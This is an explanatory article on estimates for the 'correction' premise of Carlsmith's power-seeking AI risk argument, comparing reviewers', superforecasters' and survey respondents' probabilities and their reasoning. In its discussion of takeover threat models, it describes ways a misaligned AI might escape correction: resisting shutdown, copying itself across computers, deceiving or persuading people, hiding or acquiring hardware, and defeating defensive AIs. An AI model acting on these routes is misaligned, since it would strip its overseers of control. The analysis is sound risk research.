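# Reviewer estimates of whether humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI

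## The correction premise and the questionnaire sent to reviewers

Power-seeking AI is AI that tries to gain or keep control over people, money, computers or other resources in ways its designers did not intend. Some researchers fear that such systems could take so much control that humanity never regains it, while others expect people to notice the problem and stop it in time.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lays out an argument for that risk in six premises and assigns a probability to each. Joseph Carlsmith released the draft that April, when he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes. The fifth premise is that, once misaligned AI systems have done great damage, their power-seeking will keep growing until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. Open Philanthropy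 asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviews are public, and their estimates for the fifth premise range from well under 1% to 95%.

### The six premises

All six premises have a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith picked that year because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. The table gives each premise in plain words, with his probability for it and the running product. An "APS system", which the next part explains, is an AI system that is capable, makes plans and understands what power would do for it.

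| | Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
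| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The draft's overall estimate, which people usually quote, is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising it to more than 10%. He did not publish new numbers for the separate premises, so his original 40% for the correction premise is still the figure to compare with the reviewers' answers.

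Premise 4 is the high-impact failure premise, and premise 5 is the correction premise. Carlsmith words the correction premise as "Some of this power-seeking will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently ...", where "~" means "nearly". After it he adds a bar and the numbers of the first four premises, which means that its probability is conditional: it is the probability that the correction premise is true, assuming the first four are. A conditional probability can be very different from an unconditional one. For example, a given house is very unlikely to burn to the ground this year, but much more likely to if its roof is already alight.

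Carlsmith's estimates imply only about a 13.5% chance that the first four premises are all true. His 40% for the correction premise assumes that they are. Someone who finds the whole story far-fetched can still consistently give the correction premise a high probability, because the far-fetched part is already assumed.

The name can also mislead because a high probability on the correction premise means that correction is likely to fail. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his premises in the opposite direction and expresses his view as a 60% chance that the power-seeking does not scale to disempowerment.

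A reviewer therefore has to picture a world where AI has already caused about $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith cites about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. Societies have survived costlier disasters, and systems that can do this much harm may be far from able to take over. The damage may also come from many separate systems over time, since the premise counts it collectively.

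But the same assumption also gives reason to doubt that people would correct the problem. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures to come before any damage on this scale, which he gave as one reason the high-impact failure premise might be false. If the premise is true anyway, those smaller failures have happened and the world has not responded well enough. Reviewers will tend to give the correction premise a low number if they think mainly about the size of the damage, and a high one if they think mainly about the missed chances to respond.

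### What the terms mean

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Carlsmith calls a system advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to work out the effects of, for example, gaining more computing power or stopping humans from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans in this sense, unlike a thermostat, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

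This is a lower bar than "superintelligence". Carlsmith says he deliberately erred towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even collectively. He also told one reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, that he had deliberately defined "advanced" relative to the world of 2021. Everyone may have much better defences by the time such systems exist, so a system that would be formidable in 2021 might not achieve much.

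Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it guessed wrong about a share price is behaving in an unintended way, but the fault lies in its competence. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour need not involve seeking power. He imagines an electricity grid whose controller, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but the controller is not trying to take over more computers or resist repair.

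A PS-misaligned system seeks power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives, on inputs it actually receives. A system that would seize power only in circumstances that never arise does not count. Carlsmith expects many misaligned planners to seek power because money, computing resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, which writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. For this reason, he treats the problem as different in kind from an industrial accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up.

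Correction means that people notice an AI system seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. In Carlsmith's easy case, a laboratory catches an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In his hard case, the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Nearly every review also uses the terms "warning shot" and "take-off". A warning shot is a visible AI failure that does harm but leaves people able to respond. Carlsmith introduces the phrase for misaligned power-seeking that people catch in comparatively weak systems, and he includes failures that researchers deliberately provoke in contained tests. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. It may be fast or slow, and it may leave one group far ahead of everyone else or many groups about level. Carlsmith warns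 against confusing the speed of take-off with how concentrated the resulting capabilities are. He does not assume a fast take-off, but he thinks one would make correction harder because people would have less time to learn from failures.

The words "in aggregate" in the premise cover a case where many AI systems compete with one another and humans no longer have much power, so he does not assume that a single machine ends up ruling the world. He compares this to how chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans as a group, even though no one person or government runs the planet.

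"Permanently disempowering" was the hardest phrase to define. Ben Garfinkel, in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote that some outcomes clearly qualify, such as the killing of all humans, or a government of AI systems that imprisons or persecutes them. He was unsure what else did, so he found it hard to estimate a probability. Carlsmith replied that these were close to the cases he mostly had in mind. He added futures in which humans are not persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on the scale that space would otherwise have offered.

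Garfinkel's test case was *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of emulated human minds. Carlsmith was inclined to count emulated people as human, which would greatly weaken the example. But he granted that if power were transferred through a long series of voluntary trades, and most humans would not have wanted that transfer on reflection, it would be a borderline case under his definition. A deliberate and well-informed decision to hand power to AI systems falls outside the definition.

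Read literally, the correction premise also excludes outcomes in which humans share power with a misaligned system. Carlsmith considers a standoff in which humans cannot remove such a system, or will not accept the consequences of removing it, and settle for keeping part of their power. The premise would then be false, because humanity would not have lost all of its power. Carlsmith doubts that such a settlement would last.

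### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy gave reviewers a form with twenty questions, all of which appear in the copy filled in by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Garfinkel's copy opens with the same instructions, which were to read the draft first and then answer, briefly if they liked. For each stage of the argument, the form had a short summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, a question about whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and a request for a probability. The summary on correction ended with his view that humans might well correct the problem but that doing so could be difficult.

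Question 13 covered the correction premise. It repeated the deadline and named all four earlier premises as conditions, so a careful reader could not mistake it for a question about the overall chance of an AI takeover. Question 17 asked separately for an overall probability of catastrophe.

The form asked for "rough subjective probabilities", and a footnote explained how to understand them through choices between lotteries. For example, one lottery might pay $10,000 if Kanye West becomes the next president, and another might pay $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Someone who prefers the die thinks West has less than a 10% chance. By the same test, a reviewer who gives the correction premise 20% should have no preference between a bet on disempowerment, in a world where the first four premises hold, and a bet on one face of a five-sided die. This defines what "20%" is supposed to mean,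 though the test works slightly less well here because anyone who won the bet on disempowerment would be unable to enjoy the money.

In its instructions to reviewers, Open Philanthropy called the questionnaire's claims "imprecisely operationalized" and said it wanted only a loose sense of what reviewers believed. Carlsmith likewise wrote that his premises were too vague for a prediction market. Differences of a few percentage points between reviewers therefore mean very little, though a gap between 1% and 95% is too large to explain by rounding.

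The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own. These were in the draft they had just read, and the form listed them again before asking for an overall figure. Aschenbrenner wrote his answer on the correction premise as "20%? (vs. Joe's 40%)", and he kept Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, who tried the same exercise, said they had "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". Anchoring like this would pull answers towards 40%, so the reviewers' opinions may have varied more than their published answers.

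Carlsmith replied to many of the reviews inside the documents, marking his comments with his initials in Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's. Some of his replies are as long as the objections. Nate Soares published his review as a forum post, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies in the text and a few short responses from Soares.

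### The reviewers and the dates

Carlsmith (2021) published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021 with ten reviews. He added Eli Lifland's on 14 October 2022, two weeks after Lifland had posted it himself, and Ben Levinstein's on 10 July 2023. All the reviews except Levinstein's were therefore public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Aschenbrenner's form is dated 10 August 2021 and describes his views as of about July. Carlsmith's draft uses GPT-3 as its running example of a language model.

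In October 2023 he added a separate set of forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The company Good Judgment recruited them with funding from Open Philanthropy. They answered a very similar survey, with one extra question about whether splitting the argument into premises had distorted their overall estimates.

Four of the twelve reviewers are academic philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, who is best known for his work on the philosophy of physics. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on AI alignment for years. Garfinkel researched AI governance and the arguments for AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI risk researcher, later founded the AI Futures Project, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes as a nonprofit that aims to forecast the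 future of AI. Lifland is a forecaster.

Aschenbrenner had studied economics and called himself "less steeped in the AI debate". Neel Nanda is a machine-learning researcher. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists him among its contributors at Google DeepMind. Two reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, remained anonymous. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist who works on AI, declined to make the review public in this format.

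A LessWrong reader found the choice of reviewers somewhat surprising, "particularly the lack of mainstream ML researchers". Carlsmith replied in the comments that reviewers had been found in several ways. Open Philanthropy had approached a few because it expected them to disagree with the draft, in either direction, and wanted their best objections. It had chosen a few more to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some had come through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre where philosophers and economists worked on how to do the most good. Carlsmith said he would have liked more reviews from mainstream machine-learning researchers, but learning their reactions in particular "wasn't our priority here".

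Open Philanthropy sought disagreement in both directions, so a wide spread of estimates was likely from the start, and an average of the twelve would be a poor guide to what experts in general believe. The reviewers' reasons are more useful than their numbers, because the reviewers had read the same argument, answered much the same questions, and had to say where they thought the argument went wrong.

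## The estimates compared

The table lists the twelve reviewers and Carlsmith in order of their answers on the correction premise, where a high number means the person expected correction to fail. The last column gives each person's estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Reviewers could give this estimate as a separate judgement, so it does not always equal the product of their answers. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, for example, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

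| | Correction premise (5) | High-impact failure premise (4) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 2 | far below 1% | above 80% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 30% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 65% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 80% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 64% | 63% | 9% |
| Wallace | 75% | 95% | 2% |
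| Lifland | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| Soares | 95% | 95% | above 77% |

Soares mainly answered a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It has three premises: APS systems become feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, and deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Soares gave these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and added that the numbers seemed a bit too low to him.

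Later in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he also gave quick estimates for the six premises: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The table takes his answers on premises 4 and 5 from that list. He was checking a suspicion that splitting an argument into more steps lowers the total because people avoid extreme probabilities at each step, an alleged error called the multi-stage fallacy. His six numbers multiply to about 69%, which is lower than his 77%.

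His two sets of answers are slightly inconsistent. The last premise of the short version covers premises 4, 5 and 6 of the long one, so 95% for all three together requires at least 95% for each. But his separate answers for those three multiply to only 90%. His estimate for the correction premise is therefore 95% or perhaps a little more, and the difference doesn't affect anything below.

The median of the twelve reviewers' estimates is 57%, halfway between 50% and Nanda's 64%. Excluding Soares because his figure was off the cuff lowers the median to 50%. Carlsmith's 40% is below both medians, and eight of the twelve reviewers were more pessimistic about correction than he was.

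The reviewers' median for the overall risk is just under 3%, however, against Carlsmith's 5%, and only five of them gave a higher figure than his. Tarsney, Wallace and Anonymous 1 thought correction more likely to fail than Carlsmith did, yet gave a lower overall risk. Wallace saw only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, and Anonymous 1 gave the high-impact failure premise just 10%. Both thought correction would probably fail if it were ever needed, so their lower overall figures do not reflect optimism about correction.

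### What the correction premise does to the total

Changing only Carlsmith's 40% and keeping his other five probabilities shows how much this premise matters. The other five multiply to 12.8%, so the total is 12.8% times the probability assigned to this premise.

| Correction premise | Whose figure | Overall risk with Carlsmith's other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Thorstad | 0.06% |
| 20% | Aschenbrenner | 2.6% |
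| 40% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 57% | median of the twelve | 7.3% |
| 95% | Kokotajlo and Soares | 12.2% |

The total grows about 190-fold from the lowest estimate to the highest. Most of that spread comes from the low end, since Thorstad's answer divides Carlsmith's total by 80, while Kokotajlo's multiplies it by less than two and a half. Carlsmith's 40% can shrink by a much larger factor than it can grow. Even if correction were certain to fail, Carlsmith's other numbers would put the total at only 12.8%.

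Replacing 40% with 95% raises the overall risk by about seven percentage points, and replacing it with 0.5% lowers the risk by about five, so the upward change is larger in points even though it is smaller as a ratio. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would probably care more about the points. The ratio is more useful for finding where two people disagree.

The ceiling of 12.8% also limits how much of the difference between overall estimates this premise can explain. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's estimate for the correction premise and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would have been about 12%, far below Soares's 77%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. To do that by changing the correction premise alone, he would have had to raise it above about 78%. He may equally have raised several premises slightly.

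Kokotajlo's total falls from 44% to 18% if Carlsmith's 40% replaces his 95%. The same substitution raises Thorstad's total 80-fold, but only to about 0.002%, because he gave a probability of 0.1% to the claim that aligned systems are much harder to build.

### Its share of the disagreement

Comparing logarithms shows how much of the gap between Carlsmith and a given reviewer comes from the correction premise, which these swaps do not measure. Both totals are products, so the ratio between them is the product of six ratios, one for each premise. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which gives each premise a share of the gap, and the shares add up to 100%.

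Aschenbrenner is the easiest example because he kept Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. He gave 25% instead of 65% for whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070, 20% instead of 40% for the correction premise, and 50% instead of 95% for whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. His answers multiply to 0.52% and Carlsmith's to 5.14%, so Carlsmith's total is 9.88 times as large. The three differences account for all of it:

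(65 ÷ 25) × (40 ÷ 20) × (95 ÷ 50) = 2.6 × 2 × 1.9 = 9.88

In natural logarithms, this becomes:

0.956 + 0.693 + 0.642 = 2.291

The correction premise contributes 0.693 of the 2.291, or about 30%. The next table also shows the same calculation for Kokotajlo and Thorstad. For Kokotajlo, it uses 44%, the product of his answers, because his stated 65% cannot be divided among the premises.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Aschenbrenner |
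|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 8% | −1% | 42% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 6% | 11% | 0% |
| 3. Aligned systems much harder to build | 29% | 48% | 0% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 5. Correction fails | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 1% | 0% | 28% |

Two of the columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. Thorstad's minus sign means he was slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about when APS systems would arrive, which narrows the gap between them a little.

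If all six premises mattered equally, each would have a share of about 17%. The correction premise's share is roughly twice that for all three reviewers, but it is the largest only for Kokotajlo. Thorstad's disagreement with Carlsmith is mostly about how hard it is to build aligned systems, and Aschenbrenner's is more about timing than anything else.

The correction premise accounts for about 39% of the gap between Lifland's overall estimate and Carlsmith's, and about a third of the gap for Soares, using his six quick numbers. It is the largest single source of disagreement with Carlsmith for all three reviewers with the highest overall estimates. For Garfinkel, whose overall estimate was about a tenth of Carlsmith's, it accounts for only 11%. He differed more on timing and on the difficulty of alignment. Anonymous 2 is probably an exception among the optimists, because they put both of the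 last two premises far below 1%, but they gave no figure for premise 3, so the shares cannot be calculated.

Assigning each premise a share of the gap between two estimates means little when a reviewer is more pessimistic than Carlsmith on some premises and more optimistic on others. Nanda's 64% on correction is 1.6 times Carlsmith's 40%, but Carlsmith's 80% on incentives is 1.6 times Nanda's 50%, so the two differences cancel exactly when the probabilities are multiplied. One could attribute most of the remaining gap to either the correction premise or the alignment premise, depending on which is offset against incentives.

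### The superforecasters

The 21 superforecasters were far more optimistic about correction than most of the reviewers. When they first answered, separately, in September 2022, their estimates for the correction premise ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 12%, counting one answer of "less than .5%" as a low number, which it evidently was. Only two gave more than Carlsmith's 40%, and seven gave 1% or less.

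Good Judgment classed ten of the superforecasters as experts on AI and eleven as non-experts. Their medians were close, at 13.5% for the experts and 10% for the non-experts, so knowledge of AI does not explain why the superforecasters gave low numbers.

The forecasters then discussed the questions on a shared platform with other superforecasters who had joined them, and everyone could update their answers in a final round in May 2023. By then the median for the correction premise, that a disaster would lead to a permanent takeover, had fallen to 5%. The newcomers may account for some of that fall, so it doesn't prove that discussion made the original 21 more optimistic. ChatGPT also came out between the two rounds, and the median for whether APS systems would be feasible by 2070 rose from 67.5% to 80%.

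In the final round, the superforecasters' medians were more pessimistic than Carlsmith's estimates on the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and more optimistic on the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their medians for the first four multiply to about 10%, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. The superforecasters and Carlsmith therefore roughly agree on how likely a trillion-dollar AI disaster is by 2070, but disagree about what would happen afterwards.

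By the logarithmic measure, the correction premise accounts for about 65% of the gap between Carlsmith's product and the forecasters', a larger share than for any of the reviewers in the table above. Another 27% comes from the last premise, which Carlsmith sees as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. These shares are approximate because a product of medians need not match any one person's view. The forecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%.

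Some answers are also hard to interpret. One forecaster gave 5% for the correction premise and 5% for the overall risk, though their six answers multiply to less than 0.01%. Another gave 15% for both, with a product of about 0.4%. They may have overlooked that the correction premise assumes the first four premises are true, or they may have distrusted the multiplication and estimated the overall risk directly. If they overlooked the condition, their answers to the correction premise were probably too low.

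Carlsmith did not change his estimates much in response. The arguments in the superforecasters' written reviews had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how much to trust raw numbers from forecasters whose record on long-term questions is less proven. He did say the results, along with other evidence, had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He also thought much of the disagreement might lie in how much weight people give each consideration, which is harder to argue about than whether they have missed one. He allowed that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing.

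Some skilled forecasters give higher numbers, however. Samotsvety is a forecasting group that Lifland helped found, and some of its members are also superforecasters. Most of the group had read or skimmed Carlsmith's draft, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. According to *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, almost all of them seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. The superforecasters' medians imply about 0.5% for the same outcome.

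In a later survey, eleven Samotsvety members gave a combined estimate of 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. Five of them had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, before joining the group. Their combined estimate was 14%. Social background may explain part of the difference from the superforecasters, but 14% is still high by comparison, even allowing for the later deadline. None of these figures is for the correction premise alone, so it is unclear from them whether the two groups disagree about it.

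### Other estimates

Carlsmith's reviewers had all seen his numbers before they gave theirs, but the alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) that he had put his own probabilities into the argument without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had underestimated premise 4 and moved to "something more like 4%".

Shah attributed most of the difference from Carlsmith's 5% to being more optimistic about possible remedies, and he called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The remedies in his summary include giving AI systems the right objectives, limiting their capabilities, setting high safety standards before release and correcting systems after deployment. Most of these concern earlier premises. If all of his optimism were about correction, and Carlsmith's other numbers were kept, a total of 4% would imply about 31% on the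 correction premise. His actual figure for that premise could be higher, since some of his optimism presumably applies to other premises.

A larger survey included the correction premise almost word for word. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates collected answers from 42 people for a 2022 essay contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. Their average estimate for the premise was 57.0%. The 14 who called themselves experts, fully or marginally, averaged 75.9%, so the other 28 averaged about 48%. On every other premise, the experts' average was fairly close to the whole group's.

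Several differences make it hard to compare these figures with the reviewers'. Bates asked about artificial general intelligence instead of APS systems and dropped the 2070 deadline, which gives AI more time to take over. The preceding question mentioned inputs that give AI the power to do a lot of damage, but didn't say that AI had already caused a trillion dollars in damage. Respondents also came from online communities with a strong interest in AI risk. Bates suggested that people who find AI worrying are more likely to become experts on it, which could explain the gap between the groups even if the experts know no more about correction.

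Multiplying the average estimates gives an overall risk of 29.6% for the experts and 18.7% for the whole group. Disagreement about correction accounts for about 62% of that gap on a logarithmic scale, so Bates overstates its role in saying that it drives almost all of the difference. Much of the rest comes from a question that Bates added, about whether people would deliberately order AI to do something catastrophic.

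Bates also used the answers to argue that averages misrepresent the risk. He ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one answer to each question at random and multiplied them. About half of the results were below 3%, even though the averages multiply to 18.7%. As with Carlsmith's numbers, the results are lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. But the simulations mix answers from different people, so many results combine opinions that nobody holds together. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, those who expected correction to fail also tended to think alignment was hard.

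The newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is from May and June 2026 and asked about different events. One question was how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction could be part of correcting a problem, but governments might also impose one before any disaster, or impose one afterwards that failed to stop systems already running.

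## Reviewers who expected correction to succeed

Four of the twelve reviewers thought correction was less likely to fail than Carlsmith did, who put the probability at 40%: Garfinkel (30%), Aschenbrenner (20%), Thorstad (0.5%) and Anonymous 2 (far below 1%). Moving from 40% to 20% divides the odds of failure by about 2.7 (from 2:3 to 1:4), while moving from 40% to 0.5% divides them by about 133 (from 2:3 to 1:199). A few decent arguments could justify 20%, but 0.5% requires nearly conclusive ones.

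Aschenbrenner made the most detailed case, and Carlsmith answered nearly every point of it. Aschenbrenner accepted that misaligned AI might do as much damage as climate change, noting that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI. But he doubted that such damage would lead to a takeover. Aschenbrenner would have put the overall risk at about 1.3%, using Carlsmith's probability for when APS systems become feasible and his own views on the rest.

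### Rivals that keep one another in check

Aschenbrenner described society as a collection of "depraved agents" (individuals, groups and nations) that competition generally keeps in check. He worried about China, which he called a misaligned agent that has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and probably seeks power, but he thought competition restrained it too. His other example was Amazon, which has enormous power and does not share humanity's overall objectives, yet society more or less steers it. He expected an APS system to appear in a similarly multipolar world, where many actors or AI systems hold comparable power. If it started doing damage, the others could contain it.

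Carlsmith replied that competition between AI systems addresses only the worry that a single system will take over. Misaligned systems could keep competing with one another and still leave humans and their tools behind, just as humans compete with one another and have left chimpanzees behind. Carlsmith also imagined a world of powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They are strong enough to stop one another from winning, but humans cannot compete with any of them.

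This reply defeats the simple form of the argument. Rivals protect a bystander only if one of them has a reason to take the bystander's side, or if the bystander is strong enough to matter. China and Amazon consist of people, need people's work and money, and face other groups of people with similar abilities. Misaligned AI systems might have none of these limits. *AI Survival Stories* similarly argues, in a set of replies to critics, that deterrence requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power, a condition that starts to fail once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humans.

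But the definition of an APS system requires less than that, and weaker systems could do a trillion dollars of damage while deterrence still works. Chimpanzees also could never inspect humans, bargain with them or switch them off. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that if take-off is slow and no system dominates, he expected complicated bargaining between humans and moderately powerful AI systems. He did not expect the AI systems to unite against humanity, and called this "a source of comfort". A multipolar world therefore makes correction somewhat more likely, though rivalry alone does not guarantee it.

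The outcome then depends on whether humans can keep up, and Carlsmith described two ways they might. They could learn to build aligned APS systems that are as capable as the misaligned ones. Otherwise, they could rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, good cybersecurity, control of computing hardware and existing armies. He thought aligned systems would be an excellent answer if people could build them without losing too much performance. He called relying on the other advantages "a temporary fix if it works at all", because the best AI systems would keep improving. He thought he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how much those advantages would achieve.

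A temporary fix may be enough to make the premise false, however, because the premise has a deadline of 2070. If a disaster happened in 2060 and a temporary fix held for 15 years, humanity would still have its power in 2070. This possibility should lower the probability reviewers give, even though humanity could lose power after the fix failed in 2075.

A temporary fix can also give people time to find a lasting one. In the recovery Aschenbrenner imagined, a frightening warning shot leads people to shut down the rogue system and stop building others like it. During the pause, researchers use less dangerous AI to work out how to align APS systems. Carlsmith agreed that weaker systems might help people align stronger ones, and he considered this one of the main ways things could go well. He was less hopeful about the pause, since it would require worldwide agreement to halt a large and profitable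 industry that also brings power. He also suspected that few systems would be capable enough to frighten the world into a moratorium but too weak to take over. In effect, the two disagree about whether temporary measures would last until alignment research succeeds, and neither estimated how long that research would take.

### Help from other AI systems

Aschenbrenner expected human-level language models and very capable narrow AI (AI built for particular kinds of task) to arrive well before APS systems. He expected that by the time APS systems arrived, people would have years of experience with AI and plenty of other systems to use against a rogue one. He thought long-range planning was much harder than using language, which is partly why he gave only a 25% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Developers have since turned language models into agents that plan and carry out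 long tasks, so the long gap he expected now looks less likely than it did in 2021.

Carlsmith was unsure that narrow AI would be strong enough even with such a gap. He found it highly plausible, but not certain, that systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them would be better at science, strategy and persuasion. He said it would be very comforting if this were false. Companies would then also have less reason to build planners, which would weaken the premise about incentives.

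Aschenbrenner's own answers are in some tension. He kept Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, mainly because he thought APS systems would be so useful. He suggested that explosive economic growth might require them, because simpler AI would assist human workers without replacing them. If planning makes that much difference to the economy, it may make a similar difference in a conflict. Defence might still be easier than running an economy, but he would need a separate argument for that.

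Aschenbrenner's most specific example was cybersecurity. He thought an APS system would have to hack into infrastructure and armed forces to gain much power, and he expected many advanced cyber-defence AIs to be protecting them. Carlsmith agreed that successful defences would help a great deal, but he thought attackers might have the advantage and that an AI system could also gain power by deceiving, persuading, threatening or trading with people. Good cyber defence would still help in those cases, because a system that must work through people takes longer and leaves more witnesses.

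Aschenbrenner also thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another, even if alignment in general is hard. The American and Chinese militaries, for example, would each have very strong incentives to make their AI systems defend against the other's. Carlsmith answered that if nobody can align APS systems, the defending system is misaligned too. Its owners would have to control its opportunities and incentives closely, which is nearly as hard as aligning it. They would also want it to win, which is a reason to give it more resources and freedom to act.

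This may be Carlsmith's best reply, because it implies that the military rivalry that was supposed to protect people gives them a reason to hand power to systems they cannot trust. It does not apply to defensive tools that make no plans of their own, for which the question is again whether narrow AI is good enough.

### Whether many AI systems would fail together

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different AI systems would all go wrong in the same way. He thought that to disempower humanity, they would have to be misaligned from the start and cooperate in hiding it. That would give them many chances to make a visible mistake or expose one another.

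Carlsmith pointed out that APS systems might all be misaligned because nobody knows how to align them. If ten companies each build an APS system with a 50% chance of being misaligned, and those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is only about one in a thousand. But if all ten companies use the same alignment method, and it works either for everyone or for no one, that chance is 50%. A partial solution might not help much if it works only on weaker systems or makes systems too expensive to compete.

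Carlsmith's argument is especially strong here because the correction premise already assumes that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. But AI systems that are misaligned for the same reason need not share goals, and the click-maximisers in his example are rivals. He told Aschenbrenner that he expected a lot of deception if misalignment was widespread, but did not assume the systems would coordinate it. He also did not think they needed to cooperate to disempower humanity.

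That allows for the visible mistakes and betrayals that Aschenbrenner expected. Carlsmith agreed that it would help if one AI system truthfully exposed another and thought people should try to encourage this, but he saw it as another temporary fix. He also took little comfort from warning shots. As Garfinkel summarised the worry, developers might change their methods enough to prevent the kinds of accident they have already seen, but not those the next generation of systems will cause.

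### Cutting off the computers

Aschenbrenner thought humans could physically stop AI because it runs on hardware. He wrote that the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and that Tomahawk missiles could destroy data centres. He assumed that an AI system would need most, or at least a large fraction, of the world's computing power to take over, and he asked why humans would let it.

Carlsmith agreed that it would be easier to track the largest AI projects if power depended mainly on computing hardware. But he noted that training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system could be a serious threat with only a small share of the world's computing power. Designing a biological weapon, for example, might not take much, though the system would need access to laboratories or other infrastructure. The system could also improve its own software to do more with the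 same hardware. It might hide its hardware, or get more by buying it, stealing it or persuading people to provide it.

People might also not know when to act. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith suggested that dangerous AI projects might belong to companies or governments, and that whoever controls the hardware might not be sure anything was wrong. Even if they were sure, they might have too much to lose by interfering, or there might be too many projects to stop. The missile example is easiest to imagine when the target is a single data centre that belongs to nobody important. If the system runs in a Chinese government facility, or on thousands of machines rented by ordinary businesses, the decision is much harder.

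Carlsmith's objections make it doubtful that an AI system would need most of the world's computing power to take over. They are weaker against a more modest version of Aschenbrenner's argument. Because training takes so much computing power, cutting off the supply of chips could make it hard for a rogue system to train a more capable successor, even if the original kept running somewhere. This could give people more time to correct the problem.

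### Caution about new technology

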